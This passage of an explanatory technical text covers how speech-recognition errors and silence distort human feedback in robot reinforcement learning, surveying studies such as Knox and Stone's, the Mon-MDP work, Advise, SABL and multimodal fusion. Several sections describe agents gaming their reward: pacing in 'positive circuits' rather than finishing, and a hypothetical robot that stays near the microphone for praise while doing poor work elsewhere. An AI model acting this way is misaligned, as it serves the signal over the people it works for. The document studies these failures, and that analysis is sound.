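As an illustration, imagine two actions with the same task reward. The person gives one of them +1, but it is noisy and the recogniser hears only 40% of the praise. The person gives the other +0.5, and the recogniser hears 95% of it:

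| | Person's feedback | Share heard | Average when misses count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy action | +1.0 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Quiet action | +0.5 | 95% | 0.475 |

The robot learns to prefer the quiet action, although the person likes the noisy one twice as much. More training only makes the robot repeat this mistake more consistently, because the averages settle closer to 0.40 and 0.475.

The quiet action earns more reward on average whenever the ratio of the recognition rates exceeds the ratio of the rewards. Here the system recognises praise for the quiet action 2.4 times as often, which more than makes up for that action's reward being half as large. Smaller differences in reward are easier to reverse. With the scores from the table-balancing robot, "Fine" (0.6) recognised 95% of the time would earn more on average than "Well done" (0.8) if the system recognised "Well done" less than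 about 71% of the time.

The same thing can happen with criticism. If an action deserves −1 but the recogniser picks up only 30% of the complaints, its average feedback is −0.3. It then looks better than an action that deserves −0.5 but averages −0.45 because the recogniser picks up 90% of the complaints.

Counting an unrecognised phrase as zero moves the average feedback towards zero but never past it. In a single step with equal task rewards, an action that the person consistently praises therefore cannot fall below one that they consistently criticise. This could happen with the Pioneer, because one "bad" misheard as "excellent" could outweigh several correct criticisms.

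### Missed criticism can make pacing pay

This protection disappears when the robot adds up rewards over several steps. The made-up confusion matrix has already shown that unequal error rates can make a loop profitable, and missed criticism is enough to do this without any substitutions. As an illustration, suppose that "good" (+1) for a step towards the goal is always heard, but "bad" (−1) for a step back is heard only 60% of the time. A round trip would total 0 with perfect recognition, but now it averages:

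1 + 0.6 × (−1) = +0.4

Without discounting, the robot can collect more reward by pacing for long enough than by reaching the goal. A task penalty of more than 0.2 per step would cancel this gain.

Discounting makes pacing less rewarding but does not always prevent it. Suppose that γ is 0.9, as it was for the table-balancing robot, there is no task reward, and the robot is one step from the goal. Going forward earns +1 and ends the episode. Stepping back earns −0.6 on average, but pacing between these two positions for ever gives a discounted total of about 1.58, so the robot turns back. It would finish only if reaching the goal brought an extra reward of more than about 0.58, or if γ were below about 0.86.

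NAO was less exposed to this problem because its task penalised every position except a level table, and the person's feedback stopped or became rare. A robot that hears feedback throughout a navigation task and receives a small task reward would be at much greater risk.

Human feedback can reward an agent for going round in loops even when the system receives every signal correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained agents with a keyboard gave more positive than negative reward in total. They then took 19 models of human reward, each learned from one person's feedback, and used each one as the only reward in mountain car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor (γ) of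 0.99, 18 did. They watched five of the agents that learned without discounting, and all five went round in circuits.

Many of the agents did well at the task at first, then got worse at it as they learned to collect more reward. With all 19 models, the agent's total predicted human reward was higher without discounting than when it considered only the immediate reward. However, the people had originally trained agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead.

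Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports a later experiment in which people trained agents to cross a small grid under the discounting being tested. In that experiment, 86.6% of the trainers created at least one circuit with a positive total. A recogniser that missed criticism more often than praise would add to a bias that people already have.

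### Zero means something when it is the only reward

When the table-balancing robot recorded feedback as "none", it still received the task's reward of +0.5, −0.3 or −0.5, so it learned something about its action. If the person's feedback is the only reward, the robot gets a total reward of 0 when it misses a phrase, and it cannot distinguish this from a judgement that the action was worth exactly 0.

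When a missed remark counts as 0, how good the action looks depends on the rest of the person's feedback. If one person scores actions from −5 to 5 and another from 0 to 10, a missed remark makes an action look average on the first scale and terrible on the second, though the two people may rank every action identically. Even on a scale centred on 0, a missed criticism can make a bad action look like the best one available if the recogniser has picked up criticism of all the others.

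Zero is also the value of having finished a task, because the robot receives no more reward once it reaches the goal. Finishing is therefore better than carrying on only if carrying on would bring a negative total. Counting some criticisms as zero makes carrying on look better without changing the value of finishing. That is why missed criticism made the robot in the earlier example turn back one step from the goal.

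Knox and Stone tested this by making the grid task continue after the agent reached the goal. They sent the agent back to the start and let later rewards count towards its earlier actions. Agents that could plan well then generally performed well at every discount factor tested below γ = 1. When the researchers limited the agents to updating mostly the states near their current position, as many learning methods do, the positive bias caused problems again.

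The basic mistake is to confuse a missing reward with a reward of 0. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who provides an agent's rewards and then leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Similarly, a person's opinion of an action does not become neutral when a motor drowns out their feedback. Deliberate silence is different because it may mean approval.

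### Discarding missed feedback and averaging the rest

Discarding unrecognised speech differs from counting it as zero feedback only when the robot keeps a separate estimate of the person's opinion. That estimate can be H(s,a), the average feedback the robot has heard on action a in state s. The robot adds H(s,a) to the task's reward every time it takes that action in that state, even when it hears nothing on that step.

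If the person says "Well done" (+0.8) five times and the recogniser misses two of them, counting the misses as zero gives an average of 2.4 / 5 = 0.48. Discarding them gives 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, which is what the person meant.

This rule gives the correct result in both earlier examples. The averages for the noisy and quiet actions become 1 and 0.5, so the robot prefers the noisy one. The averages for stepping forward and back become +1 and −1, so pacing earns no net reward.

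But discarding is not always accurate either. For one action, let p be the share of feedback that the recogniser hears, h the average of the feedback it hears, and m the average of the feedback it misses. Then:

true average = p × h + (1 − p) × m

counting misses as zero = p × h

discarding misses = h

If the recogniser misses any remarks, counting them as zero is unbiased only when they average zero (m = 0), either because they are neutral or because the praise and criticism cancel out. Discarding them is unbiased only when the missed remarks about an action have the same average as the recognised ones (m = h). The recogniser may miss more remarks about some actions than others, but for any one action it must recognise praise and criticism equally well.

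That condition can fail when the person's opinion of an action varies. Suppose someone praises an action (+1) half the time and criticises it (−1) the other half, so the true average is 0. If the recogniser correctly recognises 90% of the praise and 60% of the criticism, counting misses as zero gives an average of 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15. Discarding them gives 0.15 / 0.75 = +0.20, which is further from 0. Both rules make the action look better than it is, because neither corrects for criticism being missed more often than praise.

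Discarding unrecognised remarks has practical drawbacks too. The average is taken over fewer remarks, so a single substitution changes it more. If the recogniser has not yet recognised any feedback on an action, there is no average, and the designer has to choose a starting value. That value is often 0, which brings back the original problem until the first remark is recognised.

A stored average also affects learning for longer. In the 2021 trial, the person's 100 remarks affected the reward in at most 100 of the 20,000 episodes. If NAO had stored an average score for each action, the remarks could have affected every later episode. Correct feedback would have helped for longer, but a wrong score would have remained after the person stopped speaking.

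Discarding unrecognised speech also doesn't fix a bias in what the person says. Knox and Stone found positive circuits in both their mountain car experiments and their grid task, although the two treated silence differently. In mountain car, they built the models of human reward only from moments when the trainer gave feedback, so silence did not count as zero. In the grid task, each new experience started with a label of 0, so silence did count as zero.

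### What happened when agents learned from missing rewards

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared similar rules in a simulation. A robot moved around a 10 × 10 grid and watered eight plants. It received +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It could see these rewards only when it asked for monitoring, and each request carried a penalty of 0.2. The best policy was to water the plants properly without asking, but the robot first had to ask often enough to learn what to do.

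The researchers trained three kinds of deep Q-network, with ten runs of each:

- One counted every unseen reward as 0. It learned to ask for monitoring all the time.
- One skipped the whole update when it could not see the reward. It learned to ask for monitoring when it watered a plant.
- One used the rewards it had seen to train a second network that predicted the reward, and learned from the predictions. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible result.

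The first result follows from how the agent counted rewards. Watering a dry plant always earned +1, but the agent recorded 0 without monitoring and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with it. It therefore gave up 0.2 to confirm a reward it would have earned anyway. A robot that counts missed speech as zero could similarly learn to stay close to the microphone when it expects praise and do poor work where the person's complaints don't reach it.

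The second result shows that how an agent handles a missing reward matters. Skipping the update loses everything else the agent could have learned from that step, including where the action led and that it had avoided the penalty for monitoring. Predicting the missing reward keeps that information.

These agents had an easier problem than a robot that listens to speech, because they could always detect when a reward was missing and every reward they observed was correct. A robot with a speech recogniser may receive a wrong score without any sign of the error, and its estimate will then include that error. The unseen reward in the simulation was also the task's own reward, which NAO could always observe.

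Predicted rewards can also be wrong. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling made rewards visible only in the left half of the room, the agent with the reward predictor still watered the plants correctly on both sides. They then added cacti to the right half, and the agent lost 1 point each time it watered one. The agent had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. A robot could make the same mistake if its recogniser consistently missed feedback on one kind of action and it filled the gap with predictions based on similar actions.

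To make the agent more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. Their predictions tended to differ for plants whose rewards were not in the training data. The researchers then repeatedly drew ten predictors at random and trained the policy to score higher on whichever one gave it the lowest score. This policy watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as the agent with a single predictor did, and it watered the ordinary plants slightly more.

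## Game players' silence, and what an agent should infer from it

A person who watches an agent without commenting may be satisfied, disappointed or unsure. An agent that could tell these apart could learn from silence as well as from words. Researchers have studied this mainly with simple games in which people teach by pressing keys, which rules out speech recognition errors. The methods below use policy shaping, so silence can count as evidence for an action, against it or not at all. If an agent wrongly counts silence as approval, it can treat missed criticism as praise.

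### How Advise turns approvals into a probability

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Advise algorithm, in which the agent may receive the label "right" or "wrong" after an action. Advise assumes that the person knows the right answer but that noise flips some labels before they reach the agent, which is a fair description of a recogniser that makes substitutions. The designer sets C, the assumed probability that a label is correct.

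Before any feedback, Advise treats an action as equally likely to be right or wrong. If the action is right, each approval has probability C and each disapproval has probability 1 − C. If it is wrong, these probabilities swap. Bayes' rule then cancels approvals against disapprovals, so only the difference between their numbers, Δ, matters:

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Twelve approvals and ten disapprovals give the same result as two approvals and no disapprovals, because Δ is 2 in both cases, and silence leaves Δ unchanged. One wrong label cancels one correct label, whereas for the voice-taught Pioneer robot a single "excellent" could outweigh several "bad"s.

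If only one action can be right in each state, feedback on one action also affects the others. The agent gives each action a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With C = 0.8, three actions with Δ values of 2, 0 and −1 have weights of 16, 1 and 0.25, which become about 93%, 6% and 1%. The agent multiplies these by the probabilities it has learned from the task.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man, where the player collects food and avoids a ghost, and Frogger, where the player crosses a road. The table shows how much feedback increased the total reward over 300 games, as a share of the maximum possible. A negative number means the agent did worse than one without feedback.

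| Simulated feedback | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| After every action, 55% right | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| After half of actions, 80% right | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| After 10% of actions, always right | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Advise did better in most of these comparisons and never did much worse than learning without feedback. It had some advantage because it used the true value of C, while reward shaping kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. Reward shaping also made the Frogger agent loop endlessly unless each label carried a very small reward, which may have lowered its scores.

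### Overconfidence when C is too high

Suppose only 60% of the labels are right. Two approvals should then give a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, but an agent that assumes C = 0.95 calculates 99.7%. That figure implies an error in about one in 360 such cases, while the actual rate is nearly one in three.

This error also lets feedback override what the agent has learned from the task. If there are two possible actions and task experience gives the approved one a probability of 10%, two approvals should raise that probability to 20%. With C set to 0.95, they raise it to about 98%.

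Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of C with feedback that was 80% correct and came after half of the actions. Setting C to 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, while setting it to 1.0 made the agent learn faster than the true value of 0.8 did. At 1.0 the agent follows the majority of the labels on each action, and in such small games it probably collects enough labels for the majority to be right. They warned that too high a value can still lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare, and left estimating C during learning to future work.

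### Silence from Pac-Man's teachers

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games that the experimenters had played. They pressed "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one, and Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time. Even so, they stayed silent 30% of the time on average.

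All 26 participants first judged two videos with no instructions about silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same two videos, which looked new but contained the same situations and moves.

An agent using the Advise formula, with C set to 0.7, then learned from each person's judgements while playing 1,000 games. The table shows its average score over those games, so faster learning gives a higher number:

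| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which knew only one winning strategy and criticised moves that belonged to other strategies. Telling people that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful, perhaps because they had less reason to press "c". The comparison between instructions is uncertain because each of the two instructed groups had only 13 people, and everyone judged the videos with the special instructions last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

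Cederborg and colleagues then kept the judgements fixed and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Reading silence as "good" worked best on both boards, and it worked better than reading silence as "bad" even for the people who had been told that silence meant bad.

This does not show that silent people approved. The researchers also gave the agent two made-up sets of feedback, one rating every move in the videos good and the other rating every move bad. The "all good" set worked significantly better, because the experimenters had played better than random. Any rule that favoured the moves in the videos would therefore have helped, whatever the volunteers thought of them. If the videos had shown a beginner making mostly bad moves, treating silence as approval could have taught the agent to repeat them.

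### Trainers who stay silent for different reasons

Silence can also mean different things from different people. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, described each trainer with three numbers: ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺ is the chance of staying silent after an action that seems right, and μ⁻ is the chance of staying silent after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then:

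after a right action: (1 − ε) × μ⁺ + ε × μ⁻

after a wrong action: ε × μ⁺ + (1 − ε) × μ⁻

A trainer might misjudge 5% of actions and stay silent after 10% of those that seem right (μ⁺) and 90% of those that seem wrong (μ⁻). This trainer would be silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence would lower the chance that it is right to 14%. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ were swapped, silence would raise that chance to 86%. If they were equal, silence would give no information about the action.

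In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) counted these habits in online sessions where people taught an animated character to run towards approaching objects. Some participants came from dog-training forums and the rest from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

| Trainer's habit | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
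|---|---|---|
| Usually comments on both right and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
| Usually comments only on right actions | 125 | 59 |
| Usually comments only on wrong actions | 6 | 4 |
| Usually silent | 3 | 10 |

Only 10 of 746 sessions had trainers who commented mostly on wrong actions, so that their silence clearly suggested approval. Silence was much more likely to suggest disapproval, particularly among the volunteers, many of whom may have learned to train dogs with rewards alone. This is another reason not to generalise from the Pac-Man result that silence means approval.

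Loftin and colleagues built a learner called SABL that uses the three-number model to update the probability of each action. In their first study, they set μ⁺ and μ⁻ equal in SABL, so it ignored silence. It learned the whole task correctly in 53% of sessions. Learners that averaged comments as +1 or −1 did so in 17% of sessions if they ignored silence and 19% if they counted it as 0. Counting silence as zero therefore made little difference in this task, and SABL's advantage came from how it used the comments.

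Their second study tested I-SABL, which learns each trainer's habits during training. Once comments have made the right action clear in some situations, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions there, and use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The difference was statistically significant, though only 26 people finished training at least one agent.

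A simulation showed what happens when the learner gets the habit wrong. The agent had to identify which of 192 policies a simulated trainer was teaching, and the table gives the average number of steps it needed:

| How the agent treated silence | Trainer who mostly praises | Trainer who mostly criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the trainer's habit | 65 | 51 |
| Inferred the habit (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
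| Ignored silence | 153 | 191 |
| Assumed the opposite habit | usually failed | usually failed |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time, but the agent still learned. Assuming the opposite of the trainer's actual habit usually prevented the agent from finding the right policy. A designer who knows nothing about a trainer's habits therefore has good reason to start by ignoring silence.

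A trainer's habits can also change. In about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer's habit changed between the first half and the second, most often from praise alone to both praise and criticism. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports that trainers tend to comment less as learning goes on, perhaps because the agent is doing well or because the trainers are tired.

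People sometimes stay silent for reasons other than their opinion of the agent's last action. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 people how they would help robots they had watched learning in videos. Some said they would deliberately hold back, which the researchers interpret as a way to encourage independence or test whether the robot had finished learning.

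### Feedback on actions that are nearly right

SABL treats every action as simply right or wrong, but a person choosing the brightness of a lamp may be happy with several settings. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, modelled feedback that depends on how far an action is from the person's favourite. If d is that distance, the probabilities are:

approval: μ⁺ × g

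criticism: μ⁻ × [1 − (1 − ε) × g]

silence: whatever remains

where g = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the maximum chances of approval and criticism, whereas in Loftin's model they are chances of silence. The number σ sets how quickly approval fades with distance, and the small constant ε leaves some chance of criticism even for the favourite setting. For example, with μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.8, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the favourite setting gets approval 90% of the time and silence 9%. A setting one step away gets approval 55% of the time, criticism 32% and silence 13%. Three steps away, criticism rises to 79% and silence to 20%.

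Their algorithm, ABLUF, alternates between estimating the person's favourite action and estimating σ. Forty students used it to set a lamp to one of ten brightness levels for reading, watching videos and talking:

| Method | Average steps for each activity |
|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 |
| Student chooses the level directly | 7.85 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 |
| Standard trial-and-error method, with silence as 0 | 14.72 |

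ABLUF was significantly faster than the alternatives, and it also did best when 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. These results show the value of allowing for nearly right actions, but not how much of the gain came from interpreting silence. Because approval and criticism share the same σ in the model, the chance of silence can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same as distance increases. The model therefore cannot describe someone who comments on very good and very bad settings but stays silent about those in between.

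### Ten criticisms with six unrecognised

Now suppose that people teach these agents by voice. A person criticises the same wrong action ten times, and the recogniser can make out only four of the remarks. With C = 0.8, the Advise formula gives:

| What the agent does with the six missed remarks | Δ | Probability that the action is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discards them | −4 | 0.4% |
| Records them as silence and reads silence as approval | +2 | 94% |
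| Records them as silence and reads silence as disapproval | −10 | about one in a million |

Discarding the remarks leaves the agent with less evidence, but that evidence still favours the right action. Counting them as approval makes the wrong action look almost certainly right. In reward shaping, a missed criticism that counts as zero has no effect on that step, whereas here it counts as evidence for the action. When missed remarks count as approval, Δ changes sign whenever the recogniser misses more than half of the remarks.

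Reading silence as disapproval happens to give the right answer in this example. If the person had praised a good action ten times and the recogniser had missed six of the remarks, the same rule would give Δ = −2 and a probability of only 6%.

Giving silence less weight than a spoken word reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose an agent using Loftin's model assumes that the trainer mostly criticises, with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.1. If a wrong action receives four recognised criticisms and six apparent silences, the agent calculates a 29% chance that the action is right. With three criticisms and seven silences, that chance rises to 98%.

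An agent that infers the meaning of silence, as I-SABL does, has some protection against missed feedback. If a trainer always speaks and the recogniser misses 60% of criticism but only 10% of praise, a missing label is six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, and the agent can learn to count it against the action. But this works only if the miss rates are similar across actions. If one good action makes so much noise that the recogniser misses most of the praise for it, the agent will mistake the missing praise for criticism.

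### What the interface must record

To avoid this confusion, the interface has to tell the agent more than "no label". For each action, it should record whether the microphone was working, whether it detected speech, what label the recogniser returned, if any, and with what confidence. It also needs the times of the action and the speech, so that the agent can match them. The agent can then separate four cases:

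| Interface record | Effect on the agent's evidence |
|---|---|
| Microphone off or faulty | None |
| Microphone working, no speech detected | None, unless the agent has learned what this person's silence means |
| Speech detected, no label | None |
| Speech detected, label returned | One approval or disapproval |

Speech software often provides these distinctions already. In VoiceXML 2.0, a W3C standard for building spoken dialogues, a "noinput" event means the user did not speak in time, while a "nomatch" event means the system could not match what the user said. MDN, a reference site for web developers, lists separate browser events for detecting sound, detecting speech and failing to recognise it. The browser can also report "nomatch" when it has a possible transcript but its confidence is too low. A program that records all these events as "none" discards the information the agent needs.

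The record will still contain mistakes, because a speech detector can miss a word or pick up a remark meant for someone else in the room. He and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in the lamp experiment by giving students a "No Feedback" button. A button press cannot be confused with a missed word, but people have to make the extra press whenever they have nothing to say.

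## Speech and gestures combined: a table-cleaning robot and a pancake robot

When a microphone picks up a word poorly, the speaker's gestures may still make the meaning clear. Two research groups have therefore taught robots through both speech and gestures. The table-cleaning robot follows whichever recogniser has the higher confidence, while the pancake robot combines the probabilities that both recognisers give to every possible action.

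In both cases, the person advises the robot on its next action, the robot acts on its recognisers' output, and the reward comes only from the task. A misrecognised instruction can waste a step or ruin an attempt, but it does not make the reward wrong, as misrecognised praise or criticism can in reward shaping.

### Confidence from speech sounds and repeated guesses

In 2016, Cruz, Parisi and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid robot called NICO to clean a table (*Multi-modal Integration of Dynamic Audiovisual Patterns for an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario*). A cup stood on one half of the table. The robot had to wipe the empty half with a sponge, move the cup across and wipe the other half, which takes at least 15 actions. It had seven actions to choose from: get, drop, go left, go right, go home, clean and abort. It received +1 for finishing, −1 for reaching a state from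 which it could not finish, and −0.01 for every other step. It was given advice on about 30% of steps.

Like the Pioneer, NICO learned with SARSA, so a misread instruction that leads to a bad action also lowers the value of the correct action before it.

For speech, Google's recogniser returned its ten best transcripts. The program turned each transcript into a string of speech sounds and compared it with every command on a fixed list. It counted the sounds it would have to add, remove or replace to turn one string into the other, a number known as the edit distance. It then chose the closest command and calculated:

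speech confidence = 1 − edit distance / number of sounds in the command

The lowest possible confidence is 0. "Go left" has six sounds, so if the closest transcript is "go lift", which has one sound wrong, the confidence is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. "Get" has only three sounds, so one wrong sound lowers the confidence to 0.67. The program always picks the nearest command, so even unrelated speech, such as a remark about the weather, becomes an instruction, though probably one with low confidence.

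For gestures, a depth camera tracked the person's hands and a neural network classified the movement several times a second. The program reported the most common of the last five predictions. Its confidence was the share of the five that matched it, so three matching predictions gave 0.6. An extra label, "still", meant the person was not making a gesture.

Neither score is the probability that the label is right. If the network mistakes a gesture the same way five times, its confidence is 1.0. The speech score measures how well the best command fits, but not whether another command fits almost as well.

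### The more confident label wins

If the two recognisers report different labels, the robot uses the one with the higher confidence. The program also calculates a fused confidence from a number φ:

labels agree: φ = speech confidence + gesture confidence

labels conflict: φ = the difference between the two confidences

fused confidence = ln(1 + φ) / ln 3

Two perfect scores that agree give φ = 2, so dividing by ln 3 makes the highest possible result 1.

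Suppose the speech recogniser reports "go left" with a confidence of 0.9 and the gesture recogniser reports a gesture with a confidence of 0.6. If the gesture also means "go left", φ is 1.5 and the fused confidence is 0.83. If the gesture means "go right", the robot still uses "go left", but φ is 0.3 and the fused confidence falls to 0.24.

The first result is odd, because 0.83 is lower than the 0.9 for speech alone. A second recogniser that agrees should make the label more likely to be right. If the two scores were accurate probabilities, the errors were independent and each recogniser spread its remaining probability evenly over the other six actions, "go left" would be about 99% likely with agreement and about 79% likely even with the conflict. The formula correctly ranks agreement above conflict, but a designer can't treat its result as the probability that the label is right.

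The rule also needs an exception for people who only speak. Their hands are still, so the gesture recogniser may output "still" with a confidence of 1.0. If the program treated this as a competing instruction, it would override a spoken command recognised with a confidence of 0.9. The program therefore has to treat "still" as no evidence about the command, though Cruz and colleagues do not explain how they handled this case.

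To test the system, Cruz and colleagues recorded one trainer giving each piece of advice four times and used the recordings to teach simulated robots. With speech alone or gestures alone, the robots settled at an average reward of about 0.3 after more than 200 episodes. With both, they reached that level in fewer than 200 episodes and settled at about 0.4. The recordings made the comparison fair because every robot could draw on the same advice, but with only one trainer, the test doesn't show how well the system handles other people's voices and movements.

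### Why a strict threshold wastes good advice

The researchers also had the robot discard advice whose fused confidence fell below a threshold and choose its own action instead. They tried thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with 100 simulated robots over 500 episodes, and 0.25 generally worked best.

The formula shows how quickly the higher thresholds become demanding:

| Threshold | If the labels agree, the confidences must total more than | If the labels conflict, the confidences must differ by more than |
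|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | impossible |

With a threshold of 0.75, the robot ignores every instruction on which the recognisers disagree. It also ignores two matching labels with confidences of 0.6 each. Even with a threshold of 0.25, it narrowly rejects the earlier example of conflicting labels with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, although "go left" could be about 79% likely.

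There were also few errors for a threshold to remove. The speech recogniser misread one "get" as "go home", with a confidence of 0.5, and labelled everything else correctly with confidences above 0.75. The gesture recogniser identified every real gesture. It sometimes mistook stillness for a gesture (phantom input), but with a confidence of only 0.2 or 0.4. A low threshold can remove the lowest-confidence errors, but raising it much further rejects mostly correct advice.

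Whether the robot should follow doubtful advice depends on how good its own choice would be. At the start of training, a robot that picks one of seven actions at random has a 14% chance of picking any particular one, so advice that is right half the time is a large improvement. Later, the robot's own choice is usually better than such advice. Raising the threshold for accepting advice during training would reflect this, but Cruz and colleagues kept it fixed.

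The consequences of a wrong action also matter, because one wrong instruction can be enough to make the task impossible. In *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz (2017) found that, in simulations with artificial trainers, advice that was right 95% of the time worked about as well as perfect advice. When it was right 80% of the time, the robots did about as well as robots that learned alone. The trainers advised on a quarter of the steps, so in a 15-step attempt a robot would have a 54% chance of receiving at least one wrong instruction if 20% of the advice was wrong, but only a 17% chance if 5% was wrong.

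A threshold also rejects some commands more often than others, because some are harder to recognise. For the table-balancing robot, these uneven losses could change which action earned more reward. Here they only reduce the help the robot gets with certain actions, so it has to learn more about them by itself.

### A veto based on what the action would do

A recogniser can identify an instruction with high confidence even when the instruction is a bad one. In *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018) therefore added a check on the likely result of each action. A second neural network predicted the next state from the current state and the proposed action. If it predicted that the action would make the task impossible, the robot could reject the action, however confident the recognisers were. The same check applied to actions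 that the robot chose for itself.

The researchers varied how often the veto was available:

- At 30%, it already improved learning. A robot with the veto and no teacher collected about as much reward as one with a teacher and no veto.
- At 50%, the robot with only the veto did better than the robot with only a teacher.
- At 100%, robots quickly came close to the highest reward they could reach, with or without a teacher.

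In this task, a reliable veto was therefore worth more than the advice.

The veto may also explain why a poor microphone did little harm in another of Cruz's experiments. At a distance of one metre, the best of five microphones led to one misread sentence out of 33, and the worst led to ten. Robots taught through either microphone learned faster than robots without advice, with no significant difference between the two microphones. The veto was active throughout, so a misread command could waste steps but should not have ruined the task.

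The veto will not stop the robot from going left when the person said "go right" if going left only wastes time. A wrong prediction can also make the veto block good advice. Cruz and colleagues trained their network on all 371 combinations of 53 states and seven actions. A robot with such a complete model could work out the best sequence of actions without a teacher. In a real kitchen, the model would have gaps, and both the veto and the teacher would probably matter more than they did here.

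### Multiplying every probability

The more-confident-label rule uses only each recogniser's first choice. Trick, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice*, used the probability that each recogniser gave to every action. Their program multiplies the two probabilities for each action, removes actions that are impossible in the current state, and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

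P(action | speech, gesture) ∝ P(action | speech) × P(action | gesture)

This follows from Bayes' rule if we assume that every action is equally likely before the person gives any advice, and that, for a given intended action, an error by one recogniser does not change the probability of an error by the other.

The robot then draws its action at random according to the rescaled probabilities. Suppose a person wants the robot to fetch flour, but the word sounds like "flower" and there are flowers next to the flour on the shelf. With illustrative numbers:

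| | Flour | Flower |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gesture | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| After rescaling | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The robot fetches the flour 45% of the time. The Cruz rule compares only two numbers, 0.55 for flour and 0.60 for flower, so it always picks the flower. Its fused confidence is about 0.04, so even a low threshold would discard the advice.

If the same confusion occurs five times, the robot that draws its action at random has a 95% chance of fetching the flour at least once. It can then learn from the task's reward that flour was the right choice. A robot that always picks the more likely label would repeat its mistake each time.

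When the probabilities are accurate, random choice makes more mistakes than always choosing the most probable action. If one action has a 90% chance of being right and the other 10%, always choosing the first is correct 90% of the time. Drawing at random according to those probabilities is correct only 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The extra mistakes are acceptable in a simple task if random choice helps the robot escape a repeated error, but not in a task where one wrong action could injure someone.

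Using every probability can also reveal an action that neither recogniser ranks first:

| | Milk | Flour | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Gesture | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Fused | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

Both recognisers give flour a reasonable score, but each gives the other's first choice a low one. The Cruz rule would pick the roll because 0.55 is the highest single score.

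A weak second channel can still help. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) reports that gestures were especially informative when a speech classifier was uncertain about what a speaker was referring to, even though classifiers that used only gestures were right only about a fifth of the time. Multiplying the channels' probabilities works well here because an uncertain recogniser gives similar probabilities to every action and so barely changes the result, while a more certain one has more influence.

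### One recogniser wrong, then both

Trick and colleagues first compared the rules in a small simulated world of 4 × 4 squares. The agent earned +100 for reaching a goal and −100 for falling into one of two fires. During the first ten episodes, it received simulated advice from two recognisers. The researchers repeated each test 50 times and compared both rules with Q-learning without advice:

| Errors in the simulated advice | Result |
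|---|---|
| None | Multiplication was faster than Q-learning, with no significant difference between the two rules |
| One recogniser swapped left and right | Multiplication was faster than the Cruz rule and Q-learning |
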